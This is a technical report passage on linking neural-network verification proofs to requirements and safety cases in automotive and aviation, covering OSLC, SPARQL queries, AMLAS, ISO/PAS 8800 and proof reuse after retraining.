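Using part of the hash in the network's address means that a retrained network automatically becomes a new item with no proofs attached.

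The links are only useful if "verifies" means the same thing in every tool, so OSLC defines shared vocabularies for areas such as requirements, architecture and quality management. Anyone can extend these vocabularies. The "ev" vocabulary above is made up. An engineer can then search the facts with the query language SPARQL. A SELECT query returns a table, an ASK query returns yes or no, and a CONSTRUCT query builds new RDF from the facts it finds.

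Static code analysis looks for faults in a program without running it. As in network verification, a check can end in a proof, a violation or no decision. In *Integrating Static Code Analysis Toolchains*, Kern, Erata and colleagues found that OSLC had no vocabulary for such results, so they built one on top of its quality-management vocabulary. An "analysis case" lists the files to analyse and the settings. An "analysis result" groups the checks from one report, and each check points to a line in a specific version of a file.

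Their example is a car's indicator lamp, which regulations require to flash 90 times per minute, give or take 30. The C program reads a 16-bit millisecond timer that overflows after about 33 seconds and continues from a negative number. An analysis tool would report that the elapsed time can be negative, for instance when the timer goes from 32,452 to −32,684. The links should lead from the line of code with this error back to the regulation.

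Kern and colleagues propose a process in which the analysis starts whenever a developer uploads new code. A program fetches the changed files, reruns the affected analysis cases and stores the reports in a second repository. An adapter then turns each report into linked resources. They implemented only the links between code and results, for one analysis tool, while the links to the requirements remained a concept.

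The same design would suit a network solver, with the query as the analysis case. The main difference is that a fault in a network has no line number, and the closest equivalent is the counterexample and the part of the input region where the property fails.

### The Scania study

In two studies at the truck manufacturer Scania, researchers tried to extend the use of OSLC to the safety case. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a safety case that compiles the documents from every stage of development. Both studies used a software module called CMS1:Fuel, which helps calculate how much fuel is in the tank.

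In *Towards an ISO 26262-compliant OSLC-based Tool Chain Enabling Continuous Self-assessment*, Gallina, Padira and Nyberg extended OSLC's quality-management vocabulary to cover ISO 26262's verification plans, specifications and reports. They filled in the data for the fuel module by interviewing staff and reading internal documents, and translated the model into RDF by hand. Staff who reviewed the result were positive but saw that the infrastructure would mean extra work.

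For the second, Gallina and Nyberg planned a generator in *Pioneering the Creation of ISO 26262-compliant OSLC-based Safety Cases*. It would use CONSTRUCT queries to assemble an argument from the linked documents and SELECT queries to display it. They had not built the generator, so they wrote the fragment of the safety case themselves. One test case and its log support the fragment's top claim, that CMS1:Fuel "was successfully tested".

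Gallina and Nyberg present only one query, an ASK query that checks whether any item in the data has a pass result of 1. The answer was yes, but it would also have been yes if 99 out of 100 tests had failed. They recognise the danger of collecting only favourable evidence and want later queries to search for failures too.

Their published listings also contain a broken link. The verification report links to a specification at an address ending in "verificationSpecifications/1", but the specification's own address ends in "SWVerificationSpecification/1". A query that followed the link would return nothing. The ASK query didn't follow any links, so it could not reveal the mistake. An OSLC project therefore needs a routine check that every link leads to an existing item.

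### Traces that a network lacks

In conventional software, a trace can be as simple as a comment. The programmer writes "REQ_123" above a function, and an assessor reads the function to judge whether it meets requirement 123. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, engineers refine each requirement until a programmer can write code from it without further information.

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains why safety engineers can't break requirements down in enough detail or usefully link them to individual weights in the networks they find hardest. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down far enough, they could program it themselves and wouldn't need a network. After training, nobody can explain what an individual weight is for, so linking a requirement to one would not help an assessor.

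Aravantinos and Diehl, then at the German research institute fortiss, suggest tracing what goes into the training instead: the dataset, the network's architecture and the learning configuration, which includes the random seeds and software versions. They add two new kinds of trace:

- **From the requirement to the data.** "Urban driving" applies to every image in an urban dataset, so a link to it justifies none of them in particular. A "domain coverage model" divides the requirement into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each image gets a link to its situation. If one situation collects too many images, it is probably too broad.
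- **From each version to the one before.** Engineers arrive at a network by trial and error, so the justification for each change is that it improved a stated metric. The team keeps every version with its score.

A developer could defeat the second kind by delivering only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. The analysis also assumes a fixed dataset and leaves out the compiled binary, both of which would change often in a real vehicle project. A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer praised the trace of versions but objected that the coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network meets its requirement.

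An engineer can answer that objection with a solver's proof for any requirement that can be turned into a query. The proof links the requirement to the network as a whole, so nobody has to interpret the weights. But it doesn't trace each part of the network back to a requirement. Assessors of conventional code look for functions that trace to no requirement, because these may be unwanted. The braking property would still hold if the network had no second hidden node, so the proof doesn't justify including that node. It also doesn't show what else the node might do outside the region.

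*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes an exhaustive check for aviation that runs every allowed combination of discretised inputs and compares the outputs with a formal definition of the correct output. A machine-readable manifest assigns each input to exactly one network or lookup table and serves as the audit record. The check covers the whole component without links to weights, but it is practical only for components with few inputs, because five inputs with 100 values each already give 10 billion combinations.

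Usually, the only evidence linking a network to its training data is the developer's statement. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer record fingerprints of the network's behaviour and replay parts of the training when challenged, so that an outsider can check whether the run included or excluded particular data. The check can miss a false record, but this risk can be reduced. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) tracks individual samples through training, labelling each with a hash of its user's identifier. Editing the sample doesn't change that hash, so the dataset's record also needs a hash of the contents.

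### SysML v2, provenance records and bills of materials

SysML v2, the new version of the modelling language, is a natural place for the requirement itself. It has a full text notation and, according to *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026), a more rigorous definition than version 1. The braking requirement could look like this:

```
requirement def FirmBraking {
    subject c : BrakingController;
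    assume constraint { c.gap >= 0 and c.gap <= 30 and
        c.closingSpeed >= 12 and c.closingSpeed <= 20 }
    require constraint { c.strength >= 0.25 }
}
```

The "assume" part corresponds to the query's input region and the "require" part to its output condition. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) explains that an engineer uses a "satisfy" relationship to assert that the design meets the requirement, and a verification case records the evidence in its verdict. The engineer can also define a specialised version of a requirement, which may add assumptions. A proof of "firm braking on dry roads" would not verify "firm braking", even if the model lists the first as a special case of the second.

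Provenance formats describe where a file came from. SLSA records how a build system produced a piece of software, and in-toto provides verifiable claims about the steps. A bill of materials lists what a product contains. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, now have extensions for models and datasets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives an example bill of materials for a model that predicts cancer risk. It includes file hashes, the training data, the number format and the hardware, all of which the braking record also needs.

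These formats identify files well, but *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of them as automatic proof that a requirement is satisfied. The files' contents may also be unreliable. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), researchers generated bills of materials for models on the sharing site Hugging Face from information each model's publisher had provided. They checked that each file was well formed, which would not catch a wrong dataset name.

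Two other projects come closer to recording proofs. *DesCert* (2022) stores requirements, analysis results, proofs and tool settings for conventional software in RACK, a database for certification evidence, and connects them with links such as "was derived from" and "was generated by". In *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models*, Marley and Ji (2026) use test cases in a SysML model to start checks, then return the results to that model. They demonstrated this in two separate toolchains.

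| Approach | What its developers or users have shown | Used with a neural network solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's cache | Verdicts tied to file hashes and reused in proof assistants | Yes, with Marabou |
| VNVSPEC | Requirements linked to ordinary tests | Only in a code listing |
| OSLC | C code linked to static-analysis results | No |
| RACK | Proofs and analysis results for conventional software | No |
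| SysML | Results of checks on engineering models returned to the requirements | No, only proposed |
| Bills of materials | Lists of models, data and settings | No, they have listed models but not verdicts |

A manufacturer could already store Vehicle's cache as evidence and write an adapter that publishes its contents as OSLC resources. Someone would still have to define the vocabulary for margins, error bounds and timeouts.

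### Two queries an engineer would run

With the links in place, an engineer can query for requirements that have no valid proof. In the query language SPARQL, words that start with a question mark are variables that the database fills in.

```
SELECT ?req WHERE {
  ?req a ev:Requirement ; ev:status "current" .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?run ev:verifies ?req ;
         ev:verdict "unsat" ;
         ev:margin ?margin ;
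         ev:derivesFrom ?net .
    ?bin ev:compiledFrom ?net ;
         ev:status "in service" ;
         ev:roundingError ?error .
    FILTER (?margin > ?error)
  }
}
```

The query lists every current requirement unless a solver has proved it for the network in the car, with a margin larger than the rounding error. A requirement appears if the solver timed out, the car now runs a different network, or someone has edited the requirement, since version 4 would be a new item. Some properties need several solver queries, such as the cross-wind property with its two limits. If each solver run has its own "verifies" link, the requirement disappears from the list after the first success, so the link should come from a combined result that exists only when every part has succeeded.

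The other query finds the proofs that a new dataset might affect. Suppose version 7 of the GAPS dataset replaces version 6:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?run ?req WHERE {
  ?run ev:verifies ?req ;
       ev:derivesFrom+ data:gaps-v6 .
}
```

The plus sign makes the search follow "derives from" links through any number of steps, here from the solver run to the network file, then to the training run and then to the dataset. The search also finds runs whose input region came from the data, as in the method by Cheng and colleagues, which takes the region's limits from training images.

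An existing proof remains valid when new data arrives, until the manufacturer retrains the network. The input region that the proof covers is a more urgent problem if it was based on the old data, because the new data may show that real driving goes beyond it.

If nobody recorded that a solver run verifies REQ-17, the first query lists the requirement unnecessarily and someone soon notices. A missing link between a training run and its dataset is harder to detect, because the second query leaves out the affected proofs and the engineer cannot tell that they are missing. Software should therefore create the "derives from" links during training and block registration of any network file that lacks them.

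## Using the result in a safety case and keeping it valid after changes

The trace links record that a solver run verifies REQ-17, but someone still has to argue that a car that meets REQ-17 is safe enough. A safety case makes this argument with a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning steps, evidence, assumptions and context.

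### An argument for the braking network

A short argument for the braking example could look like this, written as an outline instead of a diagram:

```
CLAIM 1  On a dry motorway, there is an acceptably low risk of hitting
         the car ahead because the software brakes too weakly
  CLAIM 2  A braking strength of 0.25 is enough when the gap is
           0 to 30 m and the closing speed is 12 to 20 m/s
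           evidence: hazard analysis, closed-loop proof, track tests
  CLAIM 3  The program in the car brakes at least this hard
    CLAIM 4  The network outputs 0.25 or more in the query's region
             evidence: solver run and certificate
    CLAIM 5  The query means the same as the requirement
             evidence: review, situations sent through the full software
    CLAIM 6  The program stays within 0.000001 of the network
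             evidence: rounding bound, comparison tests
  CLAIM 7  The software brakes hard enough in all other situations
           evidence: recorded driving, simulation, road tests
  ASSUMED  The gap and speed readings are correct, and later software
           never weakens the command
           checked by: sensor tests, monitoring on the road
```

The solver's result supports only claim 4, and the argument fails if any of the other claims is false. Claim 2 is false for ordinary values, just as the following-distance property was too weak to prevent a crash. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second squared, braking at a strength of 0.25 slows it by 2 metres per second squared. A car closing at 12 metres per second then needs 12²/(2 × 2) = 36 metres, but the gap is at most 30 metres. The network may brake harder than the minimum, but REQ-17 doesn't require it to. A hazard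 analysis should catch this, and the engineers would then raise the limit or make the car brake earlier.

### Formal verification within AMLAS

Engineers can reuse the same structure for such an argument across networks. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, which the engineer fills in.

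1. **Scoping.** Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the component, and describe its role and surroundings.
2. **Requirements.** Turn them into measurable requirements on the network's performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** Collect data for development and for verification, and argue that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Train candidate networks, choose one and log the reasons for each decision.
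5. **Verification.** Check the chosen network on data that played no part in its development, independently of the developers.
6. **Deployment.** Test the network on the vehicle's hardware and monitor it in use.

Formal verification belongs to stage 5. The template has one branch for tests and another for proofs. In the proof branch, the engineer must supplement the solver's result with arguments that the formal model represents the network and its operating environment well enough, and that the formal property captures the intent of the requirement. Claims 5 and 6 in the braking argument provide part of this justification.

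Paterson and colleagues treat proofs as a supplement to tests, available for some cases and network types. They say that current techniques don't scale to many industrial networks and that local robustness can lose any meaningful connection to safety.

In their worked example, a vehicle needs its detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They translate this into a requirement that the network's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, be at least 0.90. Like the lane detector's targets, this requirement cannot be written as a solver query. To get some formal evidence, they suggest DeepCert, which adds a mathematical model of fog to each image and finds how dense the fog can become before the classification changes. If the network tolerates denser fog than the car will meet, the engineer can use that result in the safety argument. But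 the guarantee covers only the images in the verification set and only fog that matches the mathematical model. The fog results they plot are illustrative and don't come from a real network.

The detector may also report a stop sign that isn't there in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that could mean a false sign every three or four seconds, so the safety case must also show that the software that uses its output waits for several detections before braking.

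Researchers have also applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends sepsis treatment. These cases show that people can use the method, but not yet that it leads to safer systems. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case, and they say engineers need to combine it with guidance on the whole vehicle, such as ISO 21448.

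### Patterns for the whole driving system

*Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) offers two templates for claims about the closed loop. Both split a claim about the real vehicle into two parts. The first is that a model of the vehicle, connected to the actual network, is safe. The second is that this model matches the real vehicle closely enough.

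In the modular template, the engineer picks a property, proves that the vehicle is safe with any network that has this property, and shows separately that the real network has it. The cross-wind proof has this form. The evidence can come from network verifiers such as Reluplex, together with verification or falsification tools for conventional control systems. In the holistic template, a tool analyses the network and the motion together, so the engineer doesn't have to find a suitable property of the network.

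Kaur and colleagues apply the holistic template to a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar through an empty hallway at up to 5 metres per second. They use a closed-loop verifier called Verisig to prove that the car never hits a wall in the model. They argue that the model matches the real car because its equations of motion are known to work for front-steered cars at low speed. The lidar model is harder to defend, because it assumes noiseless measurements in a hallway of known shape.

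The example for the modular template is a car approaching a stationary car on a desert highway. The moving car's emergency braking system uses radar to detect obstacles within 30 metres and relies on a neural network that processes camera images beyond that. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and reacts at once, it can stop within 30 metres from speeds up to about 22 metres per second, so the network's errors matter only at higher speeds.

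The network takes images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which were too large for the verifiers of the time, so the evidence comes from falsification. A tool replaces the network with a simple function of the stationary car's position, searches for positions that this function gets wrong, and tests the matching images on the real network. The argument must then claim that the simple function never misses an error the network makes. Kaur and colleagues leave that claim open. Supporting it would take something like the error bound that any substitute model needs. Without that support, the evidence shows only that a search found no failure. Kaur and colleagues say that both cases are illustrations and are not meant to convince anyone the cars are safe.

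### The risk of false confidence

A proof may be the most rigorous item in a safety case, and it may increase readers' trust in claims it doesn't support. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, raise a version of this concern about proofs of local robustness. Nobody can list all the inputs around which a classifier should give a constant answer, and the size of the region around each one is arbitrary. They therefore find it unclear which claim in a safety case such a proof would support.

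A proof can add little to an argument whose other claims are weak. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure of the solver's result, 90% sure that a braking strength of 0.25 is enough, and 90% sure that the sensor readings are correct. The assessor can be at most 90% sure of the whole argument, and only about 81% sure if the doubts are independent. A certificate that removes the last 0.1% of doubt about the solver changes almost nothing. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a way to compute confidence values over a safety case for automated valet parking. Such figures help assessors find the weakest claim, but they can look more exact than the judgements behind them.

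Work on proofs can also distract from ordinary programming faults. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a static analysis tool on the code of the YOLO object detector and found memory errors that could cause it to load wrong but plausible weights. A proof about the weights in the file would not apply to the network running with those wrong weights.

The reply is that the fault lies in how people use the proof, and that a well-written argument makes the misuse visible. In the outline above, a reviewer can see that claim 2 has no support from the solver. The proof also needs a numerical limit and region, and those numbers exposed the 36-metre problem, which a claim such as "the network brakes adequately at close range" would have hidden.

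This reply works for a controller whose inputs are distances and speeds. Khlaaf and Ryan themselves call Reluplex promising for well-specified systems. Their objection still largely applies to a neural network that processes camera images and has only robustness proofs, so the safety case should present those proofs as minor evidence.

### What the standards ask for

Three ISO documents cover different parts of the problem in road vehicles. The years and questions in the table come from slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy.

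| Document | Editions | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | 2011, 2018 | Does the system correctly implement its specification? |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2019, 2022 | Is the specified function safe enough, even when nothing is broken? |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence | 2024 | Can we trust the decisions of the AI system? |

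For conventional software, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at its two highest integrity levels but does not require it. A trained network can run exactly as programmed and still brake too weakly, which is closer to the kind of problem ISO 21448 addresses.

The document on AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It has a clause on assurance arguments and another on verification and validation. The headings in the verification and validation clause cover component testing, integration, virtual and physical tests, and safety validation, but none mentions formal proof. ISO says the document doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks.

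*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a road-sign detector much like the one in AMLAS. A solver is well suited to some of the requirements the paper lists. For example, if the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. A solver that proves a property in some parts of a region and finds counterexamples in others provides this information. The developers must also assess how differences between the development computer and the vehicle's computer affect safety.

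UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It is built around the safety case and leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the standard explicitly suggests monitoring for abnormal cases in operation. None of the four documents requires a solver's proof about a trained network, but a manufacturer can offer one as evidence if it explains which claim the proof supports.

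EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has looked at formal proof more directly, in a project with Collins Aerospace called ForMuLA. The project's report, published in April 2023, concludes that formal methods can help meet some of the objectives in EASA's machine learning guidance, namely those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The team demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The network's output informs maintenance on the ground, so the demonstration was less demanding than a proof about flight control would be.

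EASA says the tools must scale better before engineers can use them on networks with many inputs. ForMuLA's results also feed into MLEAP, a research project EASA launched in May 2022. MLEAP's three use cases include drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and EASA plans to use the project's findings when it writes rules on AI. Unlike the headings of the automotive specification, the aviation work gives proofs a named role, but it is still preparation for rules.

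### When the network or its region changes

ISO/PAS 8800 also has clauses on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on retraining, revalidating and redeploying the AI system. After each change, the engineer can rerun every query, which is simplest when the queries are quick. For slow queries, Cheng and Yan give conditions under which an old proof also covers a changed network or a wider input region.

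Suppose retraining changes the last weight of the braking network from −0.5 to −0.6, so that

y = h₁ − 0.6·h₂

The output y falls by 0.1·h₂ compared with the old network. Since h₂ is at most 0.3 in the region, y falls by at most 0.03. The old proof had a margin of 0.05, so y is still at least 0.27 and the proof remains valid without a new solver run.

For a wider region, the engineer can use a Lipschitz constant, a proved limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the braking network, y changes by at most 1.5 times the change in x₁. If the region grows from x₁ ≤ 0.3 to x₁ ≤ 0.33, y can therefore fall by at most 0.045 below its old minimum, which is again within the margin. Larger extensions need a new run:

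| New limit on x₁ | Largest possible fall in y | Result of the quick check | Result of a new solver run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.045 | Proof carries over | Not needed |
| 0.35 | 0.075 | Undecided | Property holds, with no margin |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | Undecided | Counterexample: x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.6, y = 0.2 |

The row for 0.35 shows that a failed quick check doesn't mean the property is false. The property is false in the last row, so the manufacturer has to retrain the network, weaken the requirement at longer distances or keep the old region.

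Each of these shortcuts reduces the margin. Changing the weight to −0.6 and extending the region to 0.33 each pass the quick checks separately, but if the manufacturer does both, the checks guarantee only that y ≥ 0.222. A series of small retrainings can add up in the same way, so the engineer should subtract the possible change from the recorded margin each time and run the solver again before the margin reaches zero.

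Larger networks need a finer method, so Cheng and Yan store the limits that a bound-propagation proof produces for every layer. If the input region later grows but all inputs in the new region still lead to second-layer values within the old limits, the old proof still holds from that layer onward. In one of their examples, two inputs can now reach 1.1 instead of 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4 for a second-layer node, just above the stored limit of 12. A MILP for the first two layers shows that the node never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof covers the new region.

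For a retrained network, the solver checks separately for each layer whether all values within that layer's old limits lead to values within the next layer's old limits. These checks are small and can run at the same time. If one fails, the engineer computes wider limits for the next layer and carries them forward through the network until they fit within the old ones again. If they never fit, the whole network needs a new proof.

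Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera. They verified only the layers after the convolutions and took the input region from values recorded on the track. When new images produced values outside that region, they widened it and checked again. The new check took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time. For four fine-tuned networks, it took 4.19% to 37.52%, but these figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. They also kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning, which a manufacturer might not be able to do. Every property still held after the changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the method saves when some of the old limits fail.

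Newer tools can also compare the old and new networks directly. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this comparison as a query, and the method by Mathiesen and colleagues can certify a bound on the difference between two networks. If that bound is smaller than the margin, the property carries over to the new network.

Reusing a certificate can also save work. With the new weight, the braking certificate's split of the second ReLU can stay. The inactive case doesn't change, and in the active case new multipliers of 0.4 and 1.6 prove that y ≥ 0.36.

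Other changes leave the solver's result intact but affect the rest of the argument. Suppose the manufacturer extends the operational design domain from dry motorways to wet ones. The network still receives only the gap and the closing speed, so the query stays the same and claim 4 remains true. But if full braking on a wet road slows the car by only 5 metres per second squared, braking at a strength of 0.25 slows it by 1.25, and a car closing at 12 metres per second needs almost 58 metres instead of 36. The engineers have to revise claim 2, and probably the requirement, before they can give the solver a new query.
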